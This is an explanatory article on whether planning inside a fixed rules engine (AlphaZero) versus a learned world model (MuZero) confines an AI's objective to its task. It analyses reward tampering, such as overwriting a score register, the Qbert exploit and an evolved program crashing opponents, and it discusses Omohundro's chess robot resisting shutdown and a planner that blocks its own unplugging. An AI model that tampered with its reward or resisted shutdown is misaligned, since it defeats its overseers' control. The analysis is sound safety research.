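# Planning inside a fixed rules engine versus inside a learned world model

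## What a planner's model contains, and what it would mean to confine an objective

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing an action by first working out what several possible actions would lead to. A planning program needs a model of the world it acts in so that it can try actions out without taking them. For chess or Go, programmers can write the model themselves, since people invented the rules and they fit on a few pages. For a robot in a kitchen, or a video game whose workings nobody has written down, researchers usually train a neural network on recorded experience until it predicts what comes next. This difference bears on an old worry about goal-directed machines, which is that a program built to win a game might pursue something beyond the game, such as changing the computer memory that stores the score.

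### Tasks, models and planners

Researchers usually describe a task of many steps as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the situations that can arise), a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward function that assigns a number to each step. In chess, the state is the position plus a few extra facts such as whose turn it is, and the actions are the legal moves. The reward is 0 until the game ends, then +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), adds a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The return of a sequence is then r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, and the value of an action is the expected return after taking it. With γ set to 1 and a single reward at the end, the value of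 a chess move is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state must include everything else that affects what happens next. The position is enough for chess on a wooden board, but if the game runs on a faulty computer, some of the computer's memory is, strictly speaking, part of the state too. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) remark in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that how much to include depends on the use. The state may be the position of the dirt and the furniture for a robot vacuum cleaner, or the whole physical universe for an agent acting in the wider world. Every practical choice lies somewhere between these and leaves things out.

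Moerland and colleagues define a model as reversible access to these dynamics. The program can return to a state any number of times and try a different action from it, whereas a player in a real game can't take back a move. A planner uses such a model to choose an action by comparing the predicted results of several. It plays out sequences of actions inside the model, called rollouts, and takes the action whose rollouts have the best results. If a rollout stops before the end of the task, a value network (a neural network) can estimate the eventual result from the state it reached.

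A planner's model can be a rules engine or a learned world model. A rules engine is a program, written by people, that returns the legal actions, the next state and the score. DeepMind's game program AlphaZero searches with one. *MuZero* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020) identifies this reliance on given rules as the limit that AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, removes. MuZero and the Dreamer series of programs use learned world models, which are trained on data to predict what follows from actions. A survey called *World Models* (2026) finds no definition of the term that everyone accepts, but in work on planning it has a fairly exact meaning, a learned transition model together with a predictor of reward.

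A programmer can read the source code of a rules engine and list its variables. A learned model's contents depend on its training data and are much harder to identify. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Simulation*, compared learned models with traditional simulators and concluded that the learned ones sample from the patterns in their training data and lack a simulator's formal guarantees. Of the 163 papers in their collection that built such a model, only 6 offered a way to query the state of objects or physical parameters while the model was running. Their survey deals mostly with models that generate images and video, so the figure is weak evidence about MuZero. But MuZero represents a situation as a vector of unlabeled numbers, which is also hard to inspect.

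A planner compares plans by what its model predicts, whether that model was programmed or learned. If two plans lead to the same predicted states and rewards, the planner has no basis for preferring one, however different their actual effects. Suppose one of two equally good chess moves will keep the processor busy for another ten minutes and warm the room. A chess rules engine doesn't output temperature, so the warming can't affect which move the search selects.

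### Three claims about confinement

An objective is confined to a task if the system never chooses an action for its effects outside the task. People who say a chess program is confined in this way may mean that its search ranks plans only by task variables, that its training rewards nothing outside the task, or that the running machine has no effects outside the task. Evidence for one of these claims is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

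The claim about effects is false of every computer, since all computers draw power and give off heat. It also has no bearing on objectives. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) start from the premise that any model of a complex setting is incomplete, whether people wrote it or a machine learned it, and that actions will affect the things it omits. In one of their examples, a self-driving car drives through puddles without slowing down and soaks people on the pavement. Keeping its speed is best for travel time, and the car's model gives no weight to wet pedestrians. Saisubramanian et al. note that such side effects can occur even when the objective is good.

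Everitt and colleagues give a causal test that distinguishes the soaking from an aim. A system has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event in turn raises the reward it observes. The car can cause the soaking, but the soaking doesn't raise its reward. A planner that gained reward from soaking pedestrians would be more worrying, even if it drove down the same street at the same speed.

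The claims about search and about training do concern objectives, and one can be true when the other is false. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin in which student programs competed at five-in-a-row on an infinitely large board. One program came from an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps and varies whatever wins, and it evolved to open with a very distant move. The opposing programs expanded their record of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited. The winning program only named squares and didn't need to represent another program's memory. Yet the process that shaped it had rewarded crashes, because crashes counted as wins. Whether the program itself aimed at the crash depends partly on what "aimed" means. It had evolved that opening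 because the move crashed its opponents, and someone inspecting only the program's own representations could have missed this.

### The score register

In a 2008 talk, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro described a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If the robot's goal is to make that count as large as possible, it doesn't need to play chess, because it can simply increment the register (Omohundro 2009, transcript, *AGI-08 Talk*). A smaller version of this case is enough to show what difference the choice of model makes.

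Suppose a program plays a board game and reads the result from a score register, a location in the computer's memory. From the current position, normal play leads to a draw, worth 0. Another sequence of moves loses the game under the rules, but because of a bug, it has probability p of overwriting the register with a win (+1). Otherwise, the program gets the score for a loss (−1).

A planner with a rules engine never finds the trick. The engine has no transition from a board position to an overwritten register, so every rollout of the odd sequence ends in a forfeit and returns −1. The planner therefore plays for the draw, and a faster computer would not change that, because the extra rollouts of the sequence would also return −1.

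Suppose the planner instead uses a model learned from logs of past games, in which players tried the odd sequence ten times and it worked seven times. Moerland and colleagues describe the simplest way to learn a transition probability, which is to divide the number of times an outcome followed an action in a given state by the number of times anyone took that action there. This gives an estimate of 7/10, so the sequence is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = +0.4. Since that is greater than 0, the planner chooses the sequence.

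In general, if the model's estimate of p is q, the predicted value is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, which is positive exactly when q is greater than one half. Six successes in ten would therefore have been enough, and five would have produced a tie. The true p doesn't affect this prediction, only the sequence's actual average return, which is 2p − 1.

If the true p is 0.7, the model has learned an implementation quirk, which is behaviour that the real program or machine has but the stated rules of the task do not include, and the plan works as well as predicted. If the true p is 0, the model contains a model error, which is behaviour that it predicts but the real program does not have, and the planner forfeits every time. The true p could be 0 despite the seven recorded successes if the programmers repaired the fault after the logged games, or if the logging software recorded the results wrongly.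 A neural network can also assign a high probability to a sequence that was not in its training data, because the sequence resembles others that were.

A single prediction can contain both a quirk and an error. Suppose the fault is real but the true p is 0.4. The sequence then loses 0.2 a game on average, and honest play is better. Ten attempts will still show six or more successes about one time in six, and a planner that learned from such a log would choose the sequence. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a learned model as exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to their ranking under the true dynamics. With q at 0.7, the model's ranking is correct if the true p is 0.7 and reversed if it is 0.4 or 0. Choosing a plan because a model error makes it look good is known as model exploitation. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026)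 retells a well-known example, in which an agent learned to put out fireballs in a learned imitation of the video game Doom but could not do so in the game itself.

Quirks matter much more than errors for confinement. A planner that acts on a quirk changes the machine and gets a result it did not earn by the rules. This is reward tampering, which means gaining reward by influencing how reward is computed, or what it is computed from, instead of by doing the task. Acting on an error only makes the planner play badly. Either can produce strange plans, so such plans are weak evidence that a learned model has captured anything about the computer until someone tries them on the real program.

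The learned model also doesn't need a variable for the register. It only needs to predict that these moves, in this position, lead to a recorded win. The search still ranks plans by a task variable, the result, but the result now comes from overwriting memory. By the test of Everitt and colleagues, the overwriting is an instrumental goal, because the system can cause it and it raises the observed reward. The breach is still narrow, because a model that has learned one such sequence gives the planner only that sequence, not a general understanding of memory, processors or programmers.

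Real programs do have faults of this sort. Everitt and colleagues cite a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code through particular sequences of moves, though the idea of an AI system using it to set its own score is their hypothetical. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, report an actual case in the Atari game Qbert. Their system, which evolved a policy and did no planning, finished the first level and then jumped about seemingly at random until the platforms began to blink and the score climbed towards a million. The trick worked in 8 of 30 test runs. That rate would be too low in the board game above, where the payoffs set the threshold at one half. In Qbert, however, the trick was worth nearly a million points, so the policy still averaged about 263,000, against about 17,000 for the next best of the three training runs.

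A model can learn a quirk only if its data contain some trace of it. In Montezuma's Revenge, another Atari game, the score rolls over once it passes one million, and the software that researchers use to run the game records this as a reward of minus one million. *First return, then explore* (2020) describes the fault and notes that no earlier system had come close to the score that triggers it. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) also reports score rollovers, during training across the full set of Atari games. A model trained only on the play of weaker systems would have had no examples of the rollover, so it could easily have omitted this quirk of the machine, as a rules engine would.

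There are three views on whether planning inside a hard-coded task model, rather than a learned one, confines a system's objective to the task. *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018), a reply to Omohundro, argues that it does, because a program's goals have meaning only relative to the search space its designers defined. The second view is that learning lets the objective extend beyond the task, since a system that learns about its task from data and rewards can come to treat the reward signal itself as the goal and intervene in it. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) analyses this danger. The third view, which draws on the work of Everitt and colleagues, is that either a fixed reward function, which the planner uses to judge every predicted future, or a set of actions that cannot reach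 the place where the reward is computed confines the objective, rather than the hard-coded model itself.

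## The case that a goal defined on a game cannot reach beyond it

The view that a hard-coded task model confines a program's objective is clearest as a reply to Omohundro's chess robot. Omohundro argued that a machine whose only goal was chess would resist being switched off and would seek resources. The reply is that a goal defined on chess positions has nothing to do with power switches or money. AlphaZero is a good test case because DeepMind has published enough about how it picks its moves to check what could influence them.

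### Omohundro's chess robot

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that a harmless goal does not make a machine harmless. He claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would protect themselves, gather resources, improve their own programs and guard their goals against change, because these things help with almost every goal. He called these tendencies drives, meaning only that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

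*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), a later piece, gives the chess robot its fullest treatment. The robot has a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every possible outcome, which rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. An unplugged robot wins no games, so any future in which someone unplugs it has very low utility, and the robot acquires the subgoal of preventing this. If it expects a particular roboticist to keep trying, it has a reason to kill that person, and nothing in the utility function penalizes murder. More computing power would improve its play, and money would pay for chess books and tutors, so it also has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It would resist a change that made it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

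*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) reduced each drive to a conditional. If a system's goal is to play good chess, and being off means playing none, then it should try to stay on. The inference is hard to fault, but it applies only to a system that can work out what being off would mean. Omohundro's 2008 talk stated a similar condition, that the system must be able to predict, at least to some extent, what its actions will lead to. The same talk defined an intelligent system as one that pursues a goal by taking actions in the world, whatever its architecture, and predicted that sufficiently powerful systems would acquire the drives through learning and self-improvement. A program that plays superb chess could still fall outside the argument if it can predict only the effects of its moves within the game.

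### The reply from search spaces

The reply appeared in 2018 on the blog of Responsible Intelligent Systems (REINS), a project that Jan Broersen led in the philosophy department of Utrecht University. The post's author first objects that present AI systems have no goals at all. People write the algorithm and decide on its search space, the set of possibilities it goes through, and the goal of winning belongs to them. The author then sets this objection aside and accepts the intentional stance, which means describing a system as if it had goals because the description is useful.

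Responsible Intelligent Systems argues that a program's goals have meaning only relative to the search space on which people defined them. A chess program's goal makes some chess positions better than others, but it doesn't rank a world in which the roboticist is dead. More computing power lets the program search more of the same space, and the paper calls a step outside that space "impossible by definition". The paper applies this argument to programs built from hand-written rules, neural networks and evolutionary techniques, because it regards all of them as ways of finding good strategies within chess.

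One objection is that a program's search space could also include tactics that are not part of chess. The author considers this question-begging, since everyone should expect such a program to find the tactics that Omohundro describes. For example, people who teach chess to a military drone that can identify and kill combatants should not be surprised when it kills its opponent.

This is a large concession, because it means the two sides agree about the drone and differ over which systems have a search space that wide. The post's author doubts that a most general search space, of the sort human intelligence might have, even makes sense, since it would have to be infinite along so many dimensions. But the drone's search space only has to include the person on the other side of the board.

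According to the *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research results, the REINS researchers also believed that warnings about AI taking over "have no ground" and overestimate what AI will be capable of. The search-space argument does not depend on that forecast. It would apply to a chess program of any strength, but would offer no reassurance about a drone, even a fairly unintelligent one.

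The reply is weak because it relies on the phrase "by definition". Defining what we mean by a program's goal doesn't determine what the program will do when it runs. The five-in-a-row program from the University of Texas searched over squares on a board, and its designers had not defined any goal involving its opponents' memory, yet it evolved an opening that crashed its opponents. The reply therefore needs facts about how a particular program comes to choose its moves.

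### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero plays chess, Go and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. In a 1,000-game chess match against Stockfish, the program that had won the 2016 computer chess championship, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6 (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, 2018). It combines a rules engine, a neural network and a Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible continuations and spends more effort on the promising ones. DeepMind used the same algorithm for all three games but trained a separate copy for each. The details below are for chess.

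The network's input is a stack of 8 × 8 grids called planes. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the work, lists 119 of them. For each of the last eight positions, twelve planes mark the squares that hold each type of piece for each player, and two record whether the position has occurred before. That makes 112, and the other seven give the player's colour, the number of moves so far, both sides' castling rights and the number of moves without progress, fifty of which make a draw. The network therefore receives 64 × 119 = 7,616 numbers. All of them describe the game, and none gives the time left on the clock, the load on the processor or the contents of the computer's memory.

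From this input, the network computes a policy and a value. The policy, p, assigns a probability to each of 4,672 encoded moves (73 kinds of movement from each of 64 squares). Most of these are illegal in any given position, so the program sets their probabilities to zero and rescales the rest. The value, v, estimates the expected result on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). This output serves as AlphaZero's value network.

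In the search tree, each node is a position and each edge is a legal move. Each edge stores its prior P (the probability the network's policy gave the move), its visit count N, and the mean value Q of the positions those visits reached. AlphaZero took its search from AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program that played only Go. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe that search in four stages.

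1. **Select.** Starting from the current position, the program repeatedly follows the move with the highest score Q + U, until it reaches a position that it has not yet expanded. U is an exploration bonus, equal to c × P × √(total visits to all moves from this position) ÷ (1 + N), where c is a constant.
2. **Expand and evaluate.** The network evaluates the new position. The program adds an edge for every legal move from it, with the network's probabilities as priors and with all visit counts at zero. If the game is over, the engine's score takes the place of the network's estimate.
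3. **Back up.** The program adds one visit to every move along the path and updates each mean, counting a good result for one player as a bad result for the other.
4. **Play.** When the simulations run out, the program plays a move according to the visit counts. In matches it normally takes the most visited move. It then keeps the part of the tree below that move for its next search.

Each simulation is a rollout inside the rules engine, though it usually ends at a new position instead of at checkmate. The bonus U is large for moves that the network rates highly, and it shrinks as the search visits them. After enough visits, the measured values matter more than the network's initial rating.

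In a position with three legal moves and 25 visits so far, with c set to 1.5, each bonus is 1.5 × √25 × P ÷ (1 + N), or 7.5 × P ÷ (1 + N).

| Move | Prior P | Visits N | Mean value Q | Bonus U | Score Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 15 | 0.10 | 0.234 | 0.334 |
| B | 0.3 | 7 | 0.20 | 0.281 | 0.481 |
| C | 0.2 | 3 | −0.05 | 0.375 | 0.325 |

The next simulation goes to B. If it reaches a new position worth 0.6 to the player choosing, B's mean rises to (7 × 0.20 + 0.6) ÷ 8 = 0.25, and the following simulation also goes to B. A result of −1 would instead lower B's mean to 0.05 and its score to about 0.305, and the following simulation would go to A.

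*Pseudo code of Alpha Zero*, a copy of DeepMind's outline of the algorithm posted by the GitHub user erenon (2018), starts c at 1.25 and raises it with the logarithm of the visits. After 800 visits, c is about 1.29. After a one-minute search at AlphaZero's match speed of 60,000 positions per second, it would be about 6.5, so very long searches keep returning to moves that looked poor at first.

### What the network learns from

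The network starts with random weights and learns from games that AlphaZero plays against itself. In each position, the program runs 800 simulations and records the share of visits that went to each move. These shares, written π, become the target for the policy. When the game ends, the engine scores it, and the result z (−1, 0 or +1, seen from the side of the player to move) becomes the target for the value in every position of that game. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

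(z − v)² − π · log p + k‖θ‖²,

where θ stands for all the weights and k is a small constant. The squared term penalizes wrong predictions of the result. If v was 0.2 in a position from which the player went on to win, it contributes 0.8² = 0.64. The middle term penalizes a policy that differs from the search's visit shares, and the last term keeps the weights from growing too large.

If the search in the example had stopped at 25 visits, the shares would have been 0.60, 0.28 and 0.12, against priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The middle term would then be about 0.946, and training could lower it to 0.917 by making the priors equal to the shares. Because the search usually finds better moves than the network does alone, training the network to match the search's results improves the network, which then improves the next search.

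According to the 2017 version of the work, Silver and colleagues generated 44 million chess games in nine hours of training. They also added random noise to the priors at the start of each search so the program would try moves the network had ruled out.

The value network indirectly learns something about computing limits, because it is trained to predict the results of games between players that run 800 simulations per move. If a position is winning in theory but too difficult for such a player to convert, v will be lower than perfect play would justify. The search budget is fixed for all the games, though, and no move in training could change it.

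### Where the rules and the hardware come in

AlphaZero gets the rules from code that people wrote. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) lists three things its search uses this code for: the transitions between positions, the moves available in each position and the end of the game. The 2017 list by Silver and colleagues also includes the encodings, the scoring and some training settings.

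| Where the rules enter | What the programmers supply |
|---|---|
| Input encoding | Planes for the pieces, castling rights, repetitions and moves without progress |
| Move encoding | The 4,672 possible outputs of the policy |
| Legal moves | The edges that leave each position in the tree |
| Transitions | The position that follows each move |
| End of the game | The test for a finished game, and a maximum length for games in training |
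| Score | −1, 0 or +1 for a finished game, both in the search and as the training target z |
| Exploration noise | Its scale, which depends on the typical number of legal moves |

Programmers have some freedom in defining even a game as old as chess, such as setting a maximum length. In DeepMind's outline, a training game stops after 512 moves, counting each player's moves separately, and Silver and colleagues score games that exceed the limit as draws. Strictly speaking, AlphaZero's objective is defined on the engine's version of chess, not the official rulebook's.

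The hardware also affects AlphaZero's play, most obviously through speed. In training, every search gets 800 simulations however long they take. In the match against Stockfish, each program had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, so a faster computer would have completed more simulations, which can change the move. After the simulation that raised B's mean to 0.25, move A has 15 visits and B has 8. A slower computer that ran out of time here would play A. If further visits to B keep returning 0.25, the next eight simulations all go to B, and a faster computer that completed them would play B, which then has 16 visits.

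Timing also matters in less visible ways. AlphaGo Zero's search runs several simulations in parallel, and the program temporarily marks down lines already being explored so that the threads spread out. The order the threads finish in can affect which line the search tries next. During AlphaZero's training, thousands of chips play games with whatever weights are newest, and DeepMind's outline keeps only the last million games for training. The relative speed of these machines therefore has some effect on the final weights.

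Chance comes in through random numbers, which supply the exploration noise and help to pick moves in training. Silver and colleagues also added a little randomness to AlphaZero's opening moves against a version of Stockfish with a fixed opening book, to avoid playing the same game repeatedly. A hardware fault could also change the program's move, for example by flipping one bit of a stored visit count.

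All of these can change AlphaZero's choice, but the search cannot evaluate any of them because no edge of the tree leads to a faster processor or a corrupted visit count.

### The confinement argument

The post does not contain this kind of analysis of AlphaZero or any other program. The argument below is a reconstruction that the post's mechanism would support, and it is more specific than anything in the post.

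1. AlphaZero's move depends only on the position (including the recent history that the network receives), the network's weights, the engine, the search budget and the random seed. The timing of parallel threads can count as part of the seed, since it acts as another source of chance.
2. A program chooses a move for the sake of an effect only if the choice could have been different had the move not had that effect.
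3. The effects of a move on the computer do not alter any of the things on which the choice of that move depends.
4. Therefore AlphaZero does not choose moves for their effects on the computer.

If an operator secretly doubled the number of processors whenever a trained AlphaZero castled, castling would have a real advantage, because all later searches in the game would be deeper. But when AlphaZero decided whether to castle, it would have the same position, weights, rules engine, search budget and random seed as it would without the operator's scheme, so it would make the same choice. If it castled, it would gain the processors without having aimed to get them.

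More computing power does not weaken this argument. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that in a two-player game of this kind, the search converges in the limit to the minimax value, which is the result when both sides play perfectly. An AlphaZero with unlimited time would therefore play perfect chess, as the engine defines it, but would still have no way to find out that it runs on a machine.

The evidence that AlphaZero's goal is confined to the game comes from the program's structure, and its behavior adds little. Nobody has reported that it tried to prevent its own shutdown, but its only output is a chess move, so it would have had trouble showing such an aim.

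#### The premises

The argument assumes that the engine is closed, meaning that it returns only legal positions and the scores its rules assign them, whatever happens in the rest of the computer. In the earlier example of the score register, if some sequence of moves could overwrite the stored result, and the search ran on the same faulty code, its rollouts could find that sequence. Whether hand-written engines are as closed as the rules they implement is a separate question.

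The argument also assumes that the weights come only from results that the engine produced, under conditions that no move could alter. If the operator had started the scheme during training, giving the extra processors to whichever player castled first, that player would have searched more deeply for the rest of the game and won more often. The engine would have scored every game correctly, and the value network would have learned, also correctly, that positions after castling tend to lead to wins. The trained program would then castle more than good chess requires, because castling had brought more computing power during training.

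In this hypothetical case, the search space is still chess and the engine has no bug. Yet by the causal test of Everitt and colleagues, the program has acquired an instrumental goal outside the game, because it can bring about the extra processors and they raise its reward. The search-space reply rules this out by definition, so it is wrong as its author states it. It is also wrong to treat evolutionary techniques and neural networks as interchangeable ways of searching the same space, because their behavior depends on where the results that shape them come from. The evolved five-in-a-row program learned from matches in which crashes counted as wins, whereas AlphaZero learned from games in which both sides always had 800 simulations. DeepMind's account of AlphaZero's training gives no sign that a move could affect anything except the position.

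The last premise is that the search decides the move. The program does play according to the search's visit counts, but those counts depend on the network. In the middle of a chess game, few simulations reach checkmate or a draw, so nearly all the values in the tree are the network's estimates, and the network also supplies the priors. An experiment with AlphaGo Zero shows that much of the program's skill is in the weights. The network alone, playing its most probable move, reached a rating of 3,055, close to that of the program that had beaten the European Go champion in 2015. The whole program reached 5,185. On the scale Silver and colleagues used, a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four, so the search adds a great deal. The search can confine the objective only if the network's estimates are themselves about chess, and whether a trained network could have aims of its own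 is a further question.

### What the argument leaves open

The conclusion covers only why AlphaZero chooses its moves, not side effects such as the power used by the 5,000 chips that generated its training games. AlphaZero does not represent resources outside the game, so it neither seeks them nor limits its use of them.

People can also respond to a program's play. If AlphaZero wins, its developers may give it more computers. Omohundro's robot would count that as a success, but AlphaZero would not have planned for it. This could become a problem for the argument only if later training rewarded moves that had brought in more hardware, as in the operator's scheme with castling.

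The argument also offers no protection if the engine's rules include a threat to the computer. Suppose programmers add two features to the chess engine. Before each of the program's turns, the computer has a one-in-two chance of being unplugged, which forfeits the game, and the program can give up a move to block the plug. If the current position is worth 0.2 and a normal move leaves the plug exposed once, the expected result is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.4. If giving up a move lowers the position's value to 0.1 but removes the danger, blocking the plug is better. An unmodified AlphaZero search would choose to block it with only the goal of winning the current game, without Omohundro's larger goal of winning as many games as possible.

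This is the same case that the REINS post concedes, but without a drone. Both versions use the same search algorithm, so the original is safe because of what its programmers left out of the engine. Programmers can also add things to an engine. Google DeepMind's *AlphaZero and MuZero* reports that newer versions of AlphaZero have found faster algorithms for sorting, hashing and matrix multiplication. Those versions search over computer programs because people chose that subject.

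A confined program can also be part of an unconfined system. A robot might use AlphaZero to pick its chess moves and a different planner, with a model of the room, to move its arms and look after its battery. The confinement argument doesn't rule out the second planner guarding the plug. Omohundro's claim would then be true of the robot, even though the reply would still be true of its chess-playing part.

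## How MuZero and Dreamer plan without being given the rules

AlphaZero's search cannot account for a move's effects on the computer because a rules engine supplies every position in its tree. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, keeps the tree search but replaces the engine in that search with a neural network that learns from records of play to predict what each move leads to. The Dreamer programs, by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, also learn their models from experience, but they are trained to predict different things. That difference affects how much a model retains about the software that produced its data.

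### MuZero's three functions

In the notation of Schrittwieser and colleagues, MuZero's network consists of three functions:

1. The representation function, s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ), turns the observations so far into a latent state, a vector of numbers that stands for the current situation.
2. The dynamics function, (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ), takes a latent state and an action and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state. The superscript k counts imagined steps into the future.
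3. The prediction function, (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ), takes a latent state and returns a policy and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a board position.

In an Atari game, h receives the last 32 screens, in color and at 96 × 96 pixels, and the 32 actions that led to them. It turns these 1,179,648 numbers into a latent state of only 9,216, in a 6 × 6 grid with 256 numbers per cell. In chess the grid is 8 × 8, and h receives the last 100 positions, while AlphaZero's network received eight. MuZero doesn't receive the rules of chess, but Schrittwieser et al. knew them when they chose its inputs, and they lengthened the history so that the network could predict draws correctly.

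### Search without an engine

Before each move, h computes the latent state at the root of the search tree. MuZero then follows the moves with the highest scores, much as AlphaZero does, until it reaches one it has not tried. There it calls g once for the reward and the new latent state, without predicting what the board or screen would look like. It calls f once for the policy and value, and updates the average values along the path. It repeats this simulation 800 times per move in board games and 50 times in Atari.

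Atari games award points during play, so the search has to add up rewards as well as estimate the final value. Suppose a simulation takes two steps with predicted rewards of 0 and 10 and ends in a latent state with a value of 50. With the discount factor of 0.997 that DeepMind used for Atari, the path is worth 0 + 0.997 × 10 + 0.997² × 50, or about 59.7. The program then rescales its averages to lie between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values it has found in the tree. The same selection rule can then be used for every game without specifying the range of scores in advance.

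The actual game still runs on hand-written software, which carries out the chosen action, returns the next observation and the reward, and ends the game. It also lists the legal moves in the current position, which MuZero uses to exclude illegal moves at the root of the tree. Deeper in the tree, MuZero can't consult the software and does not exclude any moves. The dynamics function returns a latent state for every encoded move, even an illegal one such as moving a bishop through a pawn. Schrittwieser et al. explain that the network quickly learns not to suggest moves that never occur in its training games. Illegal moves are therefore rare in MuZero's tree, whereas AlphaZero's engine makes them impossible.

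The search also gets no signal that a game is over. AlphaZero stops at a checkmate and takes the score from the engine, whereas MuZero's search can continue past the checkmate and always uses the network's value, so even the value of a checkmate is an estimate. Training treats a finished game as a state that never changes, so the network should keep predicting the same result however many further moves the search tries.

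### Training on recorded play

MuZero generates its own training data by playing. For each step, the program records the observation, the action, the reward and the share of search visits that went to each action. Training then takes a recorded step t and unrolls the model from it. The representation function encodes the observations up to t, and the dynamics function is applied five times, using the five actions that MuZero actually took next. After each action, training compares the model's predictions with what the records contain for that step. The loss is

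Σₖ [ℓʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + ℓᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + ℓᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ)] + c‖θ‖²,

where k runs from 0 to 5. The three terms in brackets penalize errors in the reward, the value and the policy, and in each the target comes first and the prediction second. The last term and the policy target π, the record of search visits, carry over from AlphaZero. The reward target u is the observed reward. In Atari, the value target z adds up the next ten rewards, with discounting, and then the search's estimate of everything after them. In board games, z is the final result, and DeepMind left out the reward term because no points come before the end.

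No term in this loss compares a latent state with a board or a screen. The model receives observations only up to step t. For the next five steps it receives only the actions, and training checks only its predictions of reward, value and policy. Schrittwieser and colleagues describe the latent state as having no meaning beyond its support for these predictions. In chess, a network that predicts a strong player's next move well probably needs to keep track of most of the pieces, but it can encode them in any way and leave out a piece that doesn't affect its predictions.

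The earlier example of the score register shows how a fault could enter such a model. In board games, MuZero's value loss is a squared error, which is smallest when the prediction equals the average result. If the odd sequence of moves worked in seven of ten training games, training would push its value towards +0.4, the same value the planner got from counting outcomes in a log. For this to happen, the latent state would only have to distinguish this sequence from others that lose.

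### Value equivalence

Researchers call a model value equivalent if it gives the right rewards and values, whatever else it gets wrong or leaves out. The exact definition uses the Bellman operator. For a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to every state, this operator computes

(Tv)(s) = E[r(s, A) + γv(S′)],

the expected reward for the next action A plus the discounted value of the next state S′. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define two models as value equivalent, for a given set of policies and functions, if the operator gives the same result in both models for every policy and function in the set.

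Suppose an action leads with equal probability to state X, worth 0.6, or state Y, worth 0.2, with no immediate reward or discounting. The action is worth 0.4. A model in which the action always leads to an invented state Z, worth 0.4, gives the same answer. MuZero has to do something like this with chance events, because its dynamics function returns a single next state for each action. But if a second function values X at 1 and both Y and Z at 0, the correct result is 0.5 and the model gives 0. Grimm et al. proved that requiring correct results for more policies and functions narrows the set of acceptable models until, at the limit, only the true one is left.

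The limit is not reached if the functions are restricted to those that matter for planning, the value functions of actual policies. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, showed that many different models can then agree with the environment about the value of every policy, and that all of them lead to optimal plans. A model can give any behavior to a feature of the state that never affects value, such as the background of an image. One of their models, trained on a small maze of four rooms, included diagonal moves that the maze did not allow. Illegal moves would be a bug in a rules engine, but this model's errors balanced out, so every policy still had the correct value.

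MuZero has a weaker guarantee. Grimm et al. showed, for a simplified version of its loss and under a mild assumption about the errors, that training pushes the model towards correct values for the policy MuZero currently follows. But their proof that the plans are optimal requires correct values for all deterministic policies. MuZero's model can therefore be badly wrong about plans that MuZero doesn't try, which could include plans that rely on imaginary shortcuts or on real faults in the game software.

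### What MuZero achieved

In 2019, MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go, with a smaller network evaluating each position. DeepMind trained MuZero's learned model with searches of about a tenth of a second per move, but its play at Go kept improving with searches of up to ten seconds, by as much as that of a program with a perfect simulator. With 50-second searches, the total gain was more than 1,000 Elo points, which Schrittwieser and colleagues compare to the gap between a strong amateur and the best professional.

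On 57 Atari games, MuZero's median score was 2,041%, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%. The previous best program, R2D2, had a median of 1,921%, and MuZero beat it in 42 games. MuZero trained on 20 billion frames per game. A variant that reused old data, MuZero Reanalyze, reached a median of 731% with 200 million frames per game. Longer searches helped much less in Atari than in Go, and the benefit leveled off at about 100 simulations per move. Schrittwieser et al. suggest this is because the Atari models were less accurate than the Go model.

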